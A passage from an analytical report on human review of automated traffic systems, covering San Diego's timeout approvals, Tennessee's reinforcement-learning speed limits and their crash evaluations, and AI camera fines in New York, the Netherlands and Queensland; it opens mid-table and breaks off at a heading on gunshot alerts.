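|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 78.4% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 51.2% | 99.2% | 80% |

Every San Diego agency had to agree to a plan, so when silence counted as refusal, one agency that didn't answer could block it. Even with fairly attentive agencies, this rule would stop 78.4% of plans, including good ones. If silence counts as approval instead, all of those plans go ahead unless an agency that reviews them objects.

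The last column matters most for catching errors. If only Escondido's staff know that a water main has burst under the detour, a careful review by Caltrans won't catch the problem. If each agency has a 0.6 probability of reviewing a plan, Escondido would miss 40% of the plans sent to it, even though at least one agency would review 93.6% of them.

In practice, one agency's silence is unlikely to be independent of the others'. A storm can keep all three control rooms busy at once, and all three may have fewer staff at night. In the extreme case where they always answer or stay silent together, a 0.6 probability of answering leaves 40% of plans with no review.

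### Does silence mean consent?

One argument for treating silence as approval is that waiting delays the response to an incident. Modellers on the San Diego project assumed that retiming signals after an incident took 30 to 60 minutes without the system and about ten with it. A five-minute wait for approval would use up half of those ten minutes. If silence counts as refusal, drivers stay in the queue. An appendix to the Federal Highway Administration's *Integrated Corridor Management (ICM) Program*, published in 2019, lists a more efficient way to put plans into effect among the improvements regions wanted, because agency approvals may be required.

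The agencies had also made formal agreements beforehand. In San Diego, the regional planning body, Caltrans and the three cities signed a charter in 2009, and memoranda with the cities followed in 2012. An operational framework then set the conditions for using each agency's equipment, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Elements of Business Rules and Decision Support Systems within Integrated Corridor Management*. An agency that let a request time out had therefore already accepted the arrangement, which gave the others more reason to treat its silence as consent.

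But an agency that agrees to a rule in 2012 can't account for a water main that bursts in 2014. The 2019 appendix lists a burst water main as one reason an operator might decline a plan, along with a local outage and disruption to children arriving at or leaving school. It says that operators rarely declined plans but that their refusals remained "a failsafe in some cases". This failsafe doesn't work if the operator who knows about the burst main is away from the desk.

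Agencies can reduce this problem without going back to refusing unanswered requests by default. The appendix recommends considering whether staff at other facilities are available and, if not, whether someone else can step in. To apply this, the software could use a veto window only while an operator is logged in and otherwise send the request to a named substitute. Its log should also record whether each plan started because someone approved it or because time ran out. Otherwise, a reviewer might mistake unanswered requests for approvals.

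### Few plans and mostly simulated benefits

Neither system ran often. From October 2013 to December 2014, the Dallas system recorded 1,527 events during its operating hours of 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. and made 319 recommendations. Of these, 55 were plans the agencies could carry out, about four a month, and at least 246 only provided information. The totals leave out October 2014, when a software upgrade cut off the data, and the split between the two types is missing for August.

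In the two weeks to 13 March 2015, San Diego's software planned responses to 61 events and ran 315 evaluations, including evaluations of doing nothing. Dion and Skabardonis do not say how many plans took effect, but describe the number as very low.

The executive summary of the Federal Highway Administration's *Integrated Corridor Management (ICM) Program* reports better cooperation between agencies and better awareness of road conditions. But the evaluators did not compare traffic before and after, because the systems had run too few plans and there were too few comparable incidents. Other road projects under way at the same time would also have complicated any comparison. The estimates of time saved therefore come mainly from simulation.

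*Integrated Corridor Management Analysis, Modeling, and Simulation for the U.S.-75 Corridor* (Alexiadis and Chu, 2016) estimated a saving for Dallas of 143 person-hours a day in the two peak directions, or 22,004 a year. The freeway carries more than 330,000 vehicles a day, so the daily saving is about a second and a half per vehicle, though most of it would go to people near a crash. Travel times did not improve in the off-peak directions, and reliability did not improve in either. The simulation suggested that the system would also help during a severe incident, but the system was not operating when one occurred on 2 May 2014.

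San Diego's results were more favourable. The U.S. Department of Transportation's case study says that, in simulation, travel times and reliability improved and the benefits easily outweighed the costs. It also says the system was not in daily use and was most helpful after major crashes, sporting events and bad weather.

These results support coordination between agencies more than they support automatic approval. San Diego's experience can't show which default worked better, because the city counted silence as refusal for at most a few weeks of official operation, when hardly any plan could reach the minimum score. According to the Federal Highway Administration's 2019 appendix, heavily automated systems needed more research and testing, and corridors could benefit without them.

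### When agreement in advance can replace live approval

An operator's live approval is useful only if the operator might know or notice something the agreed plan leaves out. When that is unlikely, approving the plan in advance can be safer than asking for a decision within five minutes, because engineers have time to study the route and consult the people who run it.

Agencies in Dallas could examine each of the 400 plans as a whole, along with the speeds and queue lengths that would trigger it. In San Diego, by one estimate, the software could combine its measures in well over a million ways, although it considered far fewer. The agencies there had agreed to the detour routes, the signal plans and the rules for combining them, but nobody could have checked every combination. Two measures that are harmless separately can cause trouble together, for example if a detour and a new signal plan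 send two streams of traffic to the same junction.

Advance approval also needs a way for operators to add local knowledge before a crash happens. San Diego's operators could withdraw a traffic signal from the system. If an engineer hears about a burst main in the morning and withdraws the signals on that street, the software will not plan to retime them that evening, even if nobody is at the desk. Similarly, the agencies opened detour routes near schools in July 2014 for the summer holidays, so operators did not have to remember the school timetable during an incident. A rule like this needs an end date so that the routes close before the children return.

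Dion and Skabardonis concluded that changes to signals and ramp meters should ideally be automatic, while messages on road signs generally need an operator's approval. This makes sense because software can restore the previous signal timings within minutes, but it can't call back drivers who have already left the freeway on a sign's advice.

Treating silence as approval is reasonable for signal changes that engineers have tested, on streets where the local agency can withdraw its equipment. A detour that no agency has examined as a whole, or a closure that would cut off a neighbourhood, should wait for an answer. If the first operator doesn't respond, the request should go to someone else on duty.

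## Interstate 24 in Tennessee: automatic speed limits and recommended responses

On Interstate 24 south of Nashville, software changes the speed limit without human approval, but it only recommends other responses to a crash to the control room. The Tennessee Department of Transportation (TDOT) has built 67 gantries, frames that hold signs above the lanes, along 17 miles of the freeway. They stand about half a mile apart in each direction and display speed limits and lane closures. In a presentation, TDOT (2023) said operators needed software because the project was adding hundreds of devices for them to manage.

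Vanderbilt University and the Southwest Research Institute developed the software, which TDOT calls an AI-based decision support system. It runs no live simulation and responds within seconds, whereas San Diego's system simulated the next hour of traffic before recommending a plan.

### Two arrangements in one system

*ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (Castro and Barbour, 2025) describes software that treats speed limits, lane closures and traffic signals differently. The software sends speed limits to SmartWay, TDOT's traffic-management program, which posts them. For a lane closure, an operator first enters which lanes are blocked. The software recommends new timings for signals on the streets beside the freeway.

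The AI decision support system (AI-DSS) and SmartWay together post speed limits without an operator deciding whether to do so. SmartWay checks that the limits from the AI-DSS obey certain rules and then puts them on the signs. The two programs are therefore taking an action, although a federal summary, USDOT's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026), lists speed limits among the "recommended actions" that the AI-DSS gives the control room.

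This division has practical reasons. A suitable speed limit depends mainly on how fast traffic is moving, which radar measures continuously. A lane closure depends on which lane is blocked, which an operator can confirm on camera. The signals belong to four cities, so TDOT can't change them on its own authority.

### How the controller sets a speed limit

The current speed-limit controller learned through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained it in a traffic simulator. They simulated eight gantries on a seven-mile stretch, with heavy traffic joining from a ramp, and assumed that only 5% of drivers would deliberately obey the signs. The reward penalised high limits in congested traffic and encouraged both a gradual slowdown before a queue and high limits when the road was clear.

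TDOT planned to develop the software with data from the road, but construction delays left the team without working sensors. USDOT's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams Before Initiating Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support* (2026) advises other agencies to get their sensors and data working before they build a model.

Every 30 seconds, the controller works back along the road one gantry at a time, starting with the one that drivers reach last. For each gantry it uses five numbers:

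- the speed of traffic near the gantry;
- the occupancy there, meaning the share of time that vehicles cover the detector;
- the speed near the previous gantry that drivers pass;
- the occupancy near that previous gantry;
- the limit it has just chosen for the next gantry ahead.

The speeds and occupancies are averages over 90 seconds. The controller uses them to choose a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph, subject to four checks.

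1. A mask removes illegal options before the controller chooses. A federal manual allows a drop of no more than 10 mph between consecutive signs as drivers approach slower traffic. If the next gantry ahead will show 40, the controller can choose 30, 40 or 50, but not 60 or 70.
2. A speed-matching guard corrects extreme choices that differ too much from the speed of traffic. It applies when the controller chooses 30, or chooses 70 on a crowded stretch, and substitutes the measured speed rounded up to the next ten. If the controller chooses 30 while traffic is moving at 47 mph, the sign shows 50, or 40 if the next gantry ahead shows 30. The control room required this so that staff could easily explain the limits to drivers.
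3. A second guard enforces the maximum for each stretch, which is 55 or 65 mph in some places. Operators can also set their own maximum, for example during roadworks.
4. The last guard removes a high limit at a single gantry between two lower ones. If three gantries in a row would show 30, 60 and 50, the middle one shows 50 instead.

These checks restrict the controller's actions in advance, but they can't correct every error. The speed-matching guard uses the same radar readings as the controller. If a faulty radar reported light, fast traffic where traffic was queued, the guard would allow a limit of 70. The mask would prevent this only if the next gantry ahead already had a limit below 60.

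The controller also has no information about ice or fog, and Castro and Barbour list weather data among future improvements. An operator who knows a bridge is icy could presumably lower the maximum speed limit there, much as San Diego's operators could withdraw a traffic signal from their system.

### What "98% of the time" means

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* that, after about ten million decisions, the controller had operated up to 98% of the time without intervention from the safety guards. GovTech's *Study Uses AI to Set Speed Limits on Tennessee Freeway* describes the remaining 2% as times when control switches back to the older system, but according to the researchers' papers, the guards only adjust individual limits while the controller continues to run. Because the guards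 are software, the 98% figure does not show how often a person objected.

Six months of data show how much the percentage depends on which gantries and hours it includes.

| Share of limits that no guard changed | Westbound, all day | Westbound, peak | Eastbound, all day | Eastbound, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All gantries | 81.3% | 78.4% | 87.4% | 84.4% |
| Only gantries with a 70 mph maximum | 98.4% | 93.0% | 97.6% | 86.5% |

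The gap between the rows comes mostly from a harmless correction. The controller learned on a road where 70 mph was always allowed, so in light traffic it recommends 70 even where the maximum is 55, and a guard lowers the number. It's reasonable to leave out the gantries with a 55 mph maximum when judging what the controller learned. But even with those gantries excluded, the guards changed more than one limit in eight in the eastbound peak, when drivers most need good limits. The all-day average is higher because it includes many quiet hours when 70 is nearly always right.

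The percentages also don't reflect the mask's effect. When the mask removes the speed limit that the controller would otherwise have chosen, the controller's second choice still counts as its own decision.

More importantly, a limit can pass every check and still be wrong. A program that displayed 60 at every gantry all day, regardless of traffic, would never trigger a guard where the maximum is 70. The 98% figure shows that the controller's choices usually fit TDOT's rules. To find out whether those choices help drivers, researchers have to compare them with what happened on the road.

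### Two decisions a second

Between 8 March and 8 September 2024, the controller made 34,032,683 decisions, an average of slightly more than two a second. If an operator took five seconds to check each one, TDOT would need about 11 operators checking at all times. Operators could check fewer decisions by reviewing only those that change a sign, since many presumably don't. But each limit depends on the one at the next gantry, and the controller would often calculate a new set before anyone finished checking the last.

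Waiting for approval would also delay warnings about crashes. Zhang and colleagues identified 546 cases of unusual congestion, such as queues behind a crash, from the first half of 2024. The learned controller responded on average less than a minute after the congestion began, compared with 2.15 minutes for the older rule-based controller, although until March the learned controller ran on live data without changing the signs. The control room's database contained only 337 of the cases, entered on average more than nine minutes after they began. Staff may have noticed some of them before making an entry. Even so, Zhang and colleagues report that some staff now treat an unexpected drop in the speed limits as a sign of a crash and check the cameras nearby.

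In February 2024, before the controller took over, it ran alongside the existing software while operators reviewed the decisions it would have made. Daniel Work, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told New Scientist (republished by GovTech) that operators were satisfied for the first five minutes but that the controller had failed within ten. The team revised it before the March launch.

New versions still go through a similar process, so in effect people approve each version of the software instead of each speed limit. Researchers run each version on live traffic data for about a month without letting it control the signs, then check it against a list of required behaviour before TDOT installs it. They had taken 16 releases through this process by December 2024.

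This kind of approval can catch a recurring fault, such as slow reactions to queues, because reviewers have weeks to notice it, but it can't catch a radar that fails the following month. TDOT accepts that risk for an action whose consequences are limited because the signs show between 30 and 70 mph and the controller can correct a bad limit 30 seconds later.

### Did the speed limits reduce crashes?

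The July 2025 evaluation by Castro and Barbour compares conditions before and after the signs went live on 20 June 2023. The consultancy Stantec managed the project and also carried out the evaluation. TDOT didn't want to deprive drivers of the system's possible benefits, so the evaluators couldn't switch it off for a comparison.

To evaluate the automatic speed limits, analysts compared crashes in the year before launch with crashes in the year after. They counted crashes separately depending on whether the nearest sign was "active", meaning it showed a limit below the normal maximum. For the year before launch, they ran recorded radar data through the algorithm to find when it would have lowered the limits.

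| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits active, or would have been | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Limits inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |

The total number of crashes on I-24 barely changed while traffic grew by 6.6%, so crashes per vehicle fell by between 5% and 6%. Over the same period, crashes rose by about 19% on Interstate 65 south of Nashville and by about 9% on Interstate 40 east of it, so I-24 might have become more dangerous without the new signs. Secondary crashes, which happen in the queue or confusion after an earlier crash, fell from 7.2 to 3.6 a month. Early warnings should do most to prevent crashes of this kind.

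The split between active and inactive limits is less convincing than it looks because the rates are per calendar month, not per hour of active limits. If the limits were active for fewer hours in the second year, some crashes would have been counted in the second row instead of the first, even if the road was no safer.

The crash records are also incomplete. Over about five months, a dense network of cameras on 4.2 miles of the road detected many crashes that nobody had reported, and the control room's database contained only 56% of all the crashes the cameras detected. The share of crashes that the control room recorded rose by 7% after launch, which could have made the second year look worse than it was.

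The learned controller set the limits for only the last three and a half months of that second year. The older rules set them for the rest, so the 14% mostly reflects variable speed limits in general. But the headline of the USDOT summary attributes a 14% reduction in crashes to the AI system, and its findings omit the 12% rise when limits were inactive. The 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues gives a 26% reduction in its abstract but 14% in its table. The 26% may come from adding the 14% fall to the 12% rise, on the assumption that crashes would otherwise have risen in both conditions, but the paper doesn't explain it.

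Castro and Barbour's figures for each stage of the project don't isolate the learned controller's effect either. After the controller took over in March 2024, crashes were 16% below the average for the same months of 2021 and 2022. But they had been 18% below the equivalent average in summer 2023, before the decision support system went live, and only 1% below during the following autumn and winter.

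A University of Tennessee study, *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies* (Gu and Han, 2025), had a stronger design. It used other freeways around Nashville to predict how many crashes I-24 would have had without the speed-limit and lane signs. Rear-end crashes were 14.0% below the prediction, and crashes that only damaged property were 3.8% below. Secondary crashes fell from 213 in the two years before launch to 174 in the two years after. The learned controller was probably in control for most of the period after launch, which ran until June 2025, but the study did not separate its effect from that of the signs. The study explicitly excluded the decision support system, which it dates to late summer 2025 and which the researchers had limited access to.

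Gu and Han also found that peak congestion started 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasted 30 to 60 minutes longer. They think this is probably due to cautious settings, although traffic into Nashville also grew. Many drivers in the fast lane exceeded the posted limits, especially on the way into the city.

The two evaluations differ widely on value for money, with Castro and Barbour estimating $4.98 in benefits for every dollar of cost and Gu and Han estimating $1.13. Castro and Barbour counted one prevented death a year, worth $13.2 million, or about 44% of their estimated annual crash savings. Gu and Han left deaths out because there were too few to support a conclusion. They also assumed a shorter life for the equipment and gave future benefits less weight.

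### How often the warnings were right

Warnings are easier to evaluate than crashes because there are far more of them. Zhang and colleagues used the camera network to reconstruct traffic speeds, then simulated cars driving through that traffic. If a car would slow to below 30 mph before the next gantry, the sign it was passing should have shown 30. The learned controller showed 30 in 88.6% of these cases, compared with 74.4% for the older rules. In the other 11.4%, it showed a higher limit, such as 50, which might still have been a partial warning.

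A warning counted as false if a sign showed 30 mph but the car stayed above 40 mph all the way to the next gantry. By this measure, 1.6% of the learned controller's warnings were false.

Both figures come from 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, between 6 and 10 a.m., on the westbound side of the 4.2-mile camera stretch, although Castro and Barbour present them as results from the first year of operation. Slow traffic is common on that stretch at those hours, so a larger share of warnings could be false at midnight, when queues are rare.

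The measured accuracy also depended heavily on the choice of data. When the researchers evaluated the controller with the same radar readings it had used to set the limits, it appeared to give the right warning 98.0% of the time. Separate cameras showed misses that were not visible in the radar averages. A city that checks an AI system only against the system's own inputs can therefore greatly overestimate its accuracy.

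### Persuading the operator

For responses that go through an operator, Castro and Barbour require the system to "know what the operator should do" and "get the operator to do it". They define success as high operator satisfaction, a low percentage of suggestions modified and a low percentage ignored.

There is a reasonable case for trying to persuade operators, since good plans don't help drivers if nobody uses them. In San Diego, operators often ignored recommendations because the predicted benefits looked tiny. But the two percentages would also improve if operators stopped checking the recommendations, and could improve if the interface hid uncertainty or made changes awkward.

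The evaluation describes a situation in which operators should object to the software's recommendations. If the software sends drivers to a clear side road, that road fills up and the freeway clears, so the software may then recommend the freeway again. Castro and Barbour say these reversals can happen in cycles of less than two minutes and caused severe problems in an earlier project on Long Island. An operator who refused the third reversal in a row would be protecting drivers, but the refusal would count against the system's success.

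The evidence that operators rarely changed or ignored suggestions is very thin. The evaluators invited five staff members to take part, and four responded. Only one of them, a morning-shift operator, answered questions about the software's suggestions. That operator rated the suggestions five out of five and said the system routinely presented the expected response. The evaluators inferred from this answer that staff changed or ignored few suggestions.

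The survey had no question about how often anyone had done either. An operator can expect a suggestion and still change it, and after a few months may expect whatever the software usually produces. As an improvement, this operator suggested placing the red crosses for a full closure at the exit before it. The questions about suggestions covered September 2023 to March 2024, when the software still followed rules written by the project team, so the answers provide no evidence about the later version, in which AI also shaped the suggestions.

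Castro and Barbour planned from the start to measure operators' interventions through surveys and interviews. The evaluators used SmartWay's database for other measures, such as how long it took to clear a crash. The evaluation contains no count of the suggestions that operators accepted, changed or ignored.

### What a log of suggestions could show

A real count would show whether operators use the suggestions at all, and a sudden rise in rejections after a software update would be a good reason to investigate. But like any override rate, the count wouldn't show whether operators reject the right suggestions. Suppose two operators each receive 500 suggestions, of which 40 are faulty.

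| | First operator | Second operator |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty suggestions changed or rejected | 33 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Sound suggestions changed or rejected | 2 of 460 | 32 of 460 |
| Override rate | 7% | 7% |

The numbers are invented. The first operator is an excellent safeguard, while the second lets nearly every fault through and spoils some good plans.

Telling them apart would require a log of each suggestion, the information on the operator's screen, and when the operator opened the suggestion and responded. The log should also record whether the operator accepted, changed, rejected or never opened the suggestion, what the operator did instead, and why. Engineers would then have to judge a sample of the suggestions, including accepted ones, preferably without knowing how the operator had responded.

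I-24 is well suited to such a study because, on the stretch with cameras, engineers could check what traffic was doing when the operator made the decision. Outside researchers would also need access to the records. Gu and Han found that consultants and contractors held much of the corridor's operational data, which made it hard to obtain for an impartial evaluation.

### Detours were not yet live

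The crash figures and the survey do not cover detour recommendations, the most consequential kind the system is meant to make. The detour function was not operating during the evaluation because construction on the streets beside the freeway ran more than a year late.

It is meant to help when a serious crash sends drivers onto Murfreesboro Pike, the main parallel road. Staff can then keep the lights there green for longer, according to NewsChannel 5's *Electronic signs go live on I-24 SMART Corridor indicating speed limit changes*. The morning-shift operator, presumably drawing on tests, said the software e-mails the cities almost instantly to ask them to confirm new signal timings. Construction Equipment Guide reports that Nashville, La Vergne, Smyrna and Murfreesboro can each veto TDOT's requests because of local road conditions. If the timings change only after a city confirms them, the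 city is giving prior approval and needs someone available to answer. None of these accounts covers what happens when a city doesn't reply, a problem San Diego had to settle with a timeout rule.

A detour also needs a different kind of check from a speed limit. The controller's guards can compare a proposed limit with the measured speed of traffic, but freeway radar can't check a route through Smyrna. As in San Diego, staff who know the local streets have to do that.

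TDOT's *Interstate 24 SMART Corridor* lists automated decision support for the whole corridor in a third phase, which is still in design. TDOT could therefore record the cities' answers, and their reasons for any refusals, from the first detour request.

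## Camera fines: human review at high volume

Camera fines normally work by prior approval. Software flags a possible offence, and the driver gets a fine only if an employee agrees. One fine is a small matter, and whether it counts as high impact depends on the legal test, but there are very many cases. San Diego's software planned responses to about four traffic events a day, whereas New York City issues more than 40,000 fines a day from its red-light, speed and bus-lane cameras, according to NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations*.

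### From a bus windscreen to a fine

The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs New York's buses, has cameras from the company Hayden AI behind the windscreens of many of them. The software looks for vehicles and checks whether each one has stopped where it shouldn't, a company executive told Rose (2025) for *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras*. The MTA says the city's Department of Transportation (DOT) then receives the video, images, number plate, location and time, and city employees review them. If they approve the case, the vehicle's owner gets a notice and can pay or contest it. New York City government's *MTA bus camera violations* lists a fine of $50 for a first offence, rising to $250 for the fifth and any later ones within 12 months.

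The cameras have largely replaced police officers in ticketing bus-lane and bus-stop violations. Streetsblog NYC (2025) reported that they issued 93% of the city's tickets for these violations in December 2024, and that tickets for blocking bus stops alone had reached about 70,000 a month. MHC++ Datathon's *Lost in Transit*, an analysis of MTA data, counts 1.46 million violations in 2024 and 1.67 million in the first eight months of 2025. Those totals probably include cases that never became fines, because NBC's report on the 2024 errors put the number of fines issued since 2019 at just over 530,000.

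### The wrong fines of 2024

In 2024, cameras on two bus routes, the M79 in Manhattan and the Bx35 in the Bronx, led to about 3,800 mistaken fines. More than 870 went to legally parked vehicles. Nearly all the others were for a 60-day period when the city should have sent only warnings, though those drivers may well have blocked a lane.

NBC New York reports that the errors occurred because nobody had programmed the system to recognise the legal parking zones that interrupt the M79's bus lane, and because the warning period was set up wrongly. The MTA said it had reversed all 3,800 fines and corrected the software, and was refunding any payments.

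Hayden AI told Rose that the problem was "a configuration issue" and had nothing to do with the AI. The image recognition may have worked perfectly, but a camera can recognise a parked car and still flag it wrongly if its map of the kerb is wrong. A city that tests only the image recognition will miss this kind of fault.

### What the reviewers could see

The DOT says a person reviews every camera fine. It declined to tell NBC how many reviewers it has or how they missed hundreds of legally parked cars, so any explanation has to be based on the material available to the reviewers.

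The video for each fine sent during the warning period showed a car in a bus lane, so the reviewer could have discovered the error only by checking when fines were due to start on that route. Software could do this more reliably by blocking every fine dated before then.

To recognise the legally parked cars, a reviewer needed to know the parking rules on that stretch of kerb. The MTA's list of what it sends for review doesn't include a map of those rules or a list of exempt places. The DOT may have had its own map, but the recorded reasons for not issuing a fine also suggest a gap in the review. reports.jehiah.cz's *MTA Rejected Bus Camera Violations* lists exemptions only for types of vehicle, such as buses, emergency vehicles, some commercial vehicles and diplomats' cars, and none for places where anyone may park.

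Some errors may have been visible anyway. One driver, Johnatan Cuji, told NBC that the photo on his summons showed his car short of the line where the bus lane began. A reviewer who knew what the line meant could have rejected that case.

Reviewing cases one at a time also makes repeated errors harder to notice. George Han, who parked legally on East 79th Street, received about a dozen fines, three of them in one day. If those cases went to different reviewers, each would have seen what looked like one ordinary violation. A daily count of fines per block could have exposed the problem, since a faulty map repeatedly produces the same error in the same place.

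Errors about places have come up elsewhere. Route Fifty's *Human review, responsibility should be the ‘core feature’ of AI solutions* (2026) describes similar $110 tickets from the Alameda-Contra Costa Transit District in California, which also said that staff reviewed its cases. In Hempstead, New York, a Newsday investigation found up to 80,000 school-bus camera tickets from four school districts that were not part of the program. The vendor, BusPatrol, maintains that these tickets were proper. A reviewer could not settle this dispute by watching footage of a car passing a stopped bus.

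### Fourteen seconds a case

A reviewer who handles 2,000 cases in an eight-hour shift without breaks has 14.4 seconds for each. If the video lasts ten seconds, that leaves about four seconds to check the plate, the place and the time. The table shows how many reviewers New York would need for 40,000 cases a day at different review speeds.

| Time per case | Cases per eight-hour shift | Reviewers needed each day |
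|---|---|---|
| 14.4 seconds | 2,000 | 20 |
| 24 seconds | 1,200 | 34 |
| 1 minute | 480 | 84 |
| 3 minutes | 160 | 250 |

The real need is higher, because the 40,000 are fines issued and reviewers also spend time on cases they reject.

The 24-second row is based on a real but old figure. KPBS (2012), citing the *Baltimore Sun*, reported that Baltimore's police department said a single officer could review up to 1,200 citations a day. That year, driver Daniel Doty received a $40 ticket for driving at 38 mph in a 25 mph zone. WTOP's *Baltimore speed cam cites a stopped car* (2012) reported that the two photos on the ticket showed his car stopped at a red light with its brake lights on. The city's contractor and a police officer were both supposed to have checked the ticket.

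Doty's case differs from most of the New York errors because the reviewers had the evidence on the ticket itself. More time might have helped them, but it would have done little to help a New York reviewer who didn't know when a route's warning period ended. Nobody has published how long the reviewers in Doty's case took.

### Dutch phone cameras: a hand without a phone

Dutch police use a camera system called MONOcam to catch drivers holding phones. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, the software finds a number plate, then the windscreen above it, and searches the driver's side for hands, devices and phone holders. If it detects a hand holding a device outside a holder, it saves the photos as a possible offence. An employee then approves or rejects them.

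In November 2023 Tim Hansen, who works with AI, received a fine of €380 plus €9 in administrative costs for using a phone while driving, according to his own account in the AI Incident Database. He requested the photo, which showed him scratching his head. A person had checked the photo and approved the fine. Hansen contested it and faced a wait of up to 26 weeks for a verdict, according to East Coast Radio's *AI traffic cam gets it wrong, motorist fined R7,000*.

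A still image of a hand beside an ear is hard to read, and a quick check is likely to repeat the software's mistake even without automation bias. Jacaranda FM's *Motorist claims he was incorrectly fined by AI-traffic camera* reports that Hansen himself thought at first glance that he was on the phone, and noticed his empty hand only when he looked more closely. PetaPixel's *Dutch Woman Fined $500 After Traffic Camera Mistakes Ice Pack for Phone* (2025) reports that another Dutch driver was fined in July 2025 after holding an ice pack to her face on the way home from the dentist.

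Two cases can't show how common such errors are. DutchNews.nl's *Many more are caught using phone in traffic thanks to camera* (2026) reports that new cameras for detecting distracted drivers led to some 73,000 fines in 2025. At that volume, even an error rate of one in 1,000 would mean 73 wrong fines a year. MONOcam's reviewers are also hard to evaluate because, under its rules, the police immediately delete the data on every case that an employee rejects. This protects innocent drivers' privacy but prevents anyone from later comparing the rejected images with the approved ones.

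### Queensland's three rounds of checking

The Australian state of Queensland publishes much more about its phone and seatbelt cameras. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the number of cases at each stage in 2024.

| Stage | Cases | Share that went further |
|---|---|---|
| AI assesses photos | 208.4 million | 1.3% |
| Vendor's staff review the flagged cases | 2.7 million | 5% |
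| Two state employees review each remaining case | 137,000 | 83% |
| Fines issued, including some later withdrawn | 114,000 | |

The vendor's staff rejected about 95% of what the AI flagged. The rate is high partly because the AI deliberately passes on many doubtful cases, so that people can check more of its work while the vendor improves it.

This filtering makes careful review feasible when the state decides on a fine. If both state employees spent a minute on each of the 137,000 cases, the work would take about 4,600 hours a year, or two to three full-time jobs. A second reviewer is most useful if they don't know what the first one decided.

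Queensland's transport department also audits the system every week to check that the AI's results are consistent with human assessments. Such an audit finds cases where the AI and the reviewers disagree, but it would miss errors they share, such as mistaking an ice pack for a phone. The Queensland Audit Office concluded that the department still had to assess how complete and effective its safeguards were, including human review.

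The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Glance DOT Speed Cameras* (2024) concluded that the DOT had issued speed-camera tickets accurately. This is some evidence that review can work at high volume, at least when the offence is a measured speed rather than a judgement about a kerb. But the DOT did not check the cases that its contractor, Verra Mobility, rejected before city staff saw them. Streetsblog NYC (2024) reported that Verra rejected 36.6% of photos in 2022 and 41.5% in the first half of 2023. The Comptroller estimated that the lack of checks might have cost the city more than $100 million.

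### Can appeals replace careful review?

There is a sensible argument for light review. A $50 fine is small and, unlike a crash, can be reversed with a refund. The driver often has better evidence than any reviewer. In November 2026, a Los Angeles couple contested a $293 bus-lane ticket with dashcam video that they say shows them turning into a garage (Silva, 2026, *LA couple fights $293 AI bus lane ticket*). Slower review would also cost money and could delay enforcement that helps bus passengers. The MTA credits its cameras with 5% faster buses and 20% fewer collisions on the routes that have them, but *The MTA bus routes that slowed down* (Quigley, 2026) found at least nine routes where speeds had fallen by 2% or more.

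The argument depends on wrongly fined people appealing, and many have good reason not to. Contesting a $50 fine can take more time than the money is worth, and a driver may not remember where they stopped weeks earlier. In Baltimore, a driver who neither pays nor contests a camera fine by the due date automatically admits liability, according to the Baltimore City Department of Transportation. Silence counts as agreement, as it does with San Diego's unanswered requests, but in Baltimore the silent party is the driver who has to pay.

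Successful appeals undercount errors. Suppose a city issues 100,000 fines, of which 1,000 are wrong. If 100 of the wrongly fined drivers appeal and 70 win, the city overturns 0.07% of its fines, while the true error rate is 1%. An official who judged the reviewers by successful appeals would underestimate their error rate by a factor of about 14.

The success rate of appeals can overstate how often cameras are wrong, partly because drivers with a strong case are more likely to appeal. Newsday reports that Suffolk County, New York, dismissed nearly 90% of 9,000 contested school-bus camera tickets, but it did so after a court ruling, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the cameras were wrong.

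Even a driver who appeals may get nowhere. Han first fought his tickets through the courts, which Rose reports "wasn't working very well", and the apologies came only after a television station took up his story. Repeated errors also add up, with five wrong fines in a year totaling $750 under New York's rising scale. In Miami-Dade County, Florida, thousands of school-bus camera tickets were dismissed because of faulty paperwork, but nobody told 5,400 of the drivers, according to the audit described in the Miami Herald's *Audit*.

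Rechecking a random sample would give a better estimate, as it would for I-24's suggestions. The sample should include fines that drivers have already paid, and the staff who check it need the full video and the parking rules for each street. When they find a fault in the map, the city should refund everyone affected without waiting for complaints.

### What trained reviewers need

In April 2026, Route Fifty reported that experts say well-trained human reviewers remain critical when agencies use AI for parking fines. Marc Pfeiffer, a policy fellow at Rutgers University, argued that AI output sounds confident, and that staff who understand its limits are more likely to double-check it. Such training might have helped with Hansen's photo, but it would not have given New York's reviewers a correct map. Both transit agencies in the article already had people checking the tickets.

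San Francisco will soon have to decide how much time to give its reviewers. Its transport agency has approved a contract with Hayden AI, but the city's Board of Supervisors must still vote on it. In *SFMTA Approves $55 Million AI Camera System*, Maxwell (2026) expects that vote in February 2027. Two officers now search through bus footage and issue about 20 citations a day. The agency expects about 100 a day once AI picks out the clips, and officers will still review every one.

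How long two officers can spend on each flagged case depends on how many flags are wrong. If half the flags lead to a citation, the officers would review 200 cases a day and have nearly five minutes for each. If only one in 20 does, as at the vendor's stage in Queensland, they would review 2,000 cases a day and have less than 29 seconds for each. The agency plans a 60-day warning period from May 2027, which gives it time to measure how many flags hold up and hire more reviewers before the first fines go out in July.

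## Gunshot and gun-detection alerts: human review under time pressure

When software detects a possible gunshot or gun, someone has to decide within a minute or two whether to send police, who then set out expecting to meet an armed person. If the alert is wrong, the city can't undo an armed stop the way it can refund a parking fine. Two US systems that work at this speed are ShotSpotter, which picks up gunfire through microphones around a city, and Omnilert, which searches school camera footage for guns. In both, a person checks what the software has flagged before anyone sends police.

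### From a bang to a patrol car

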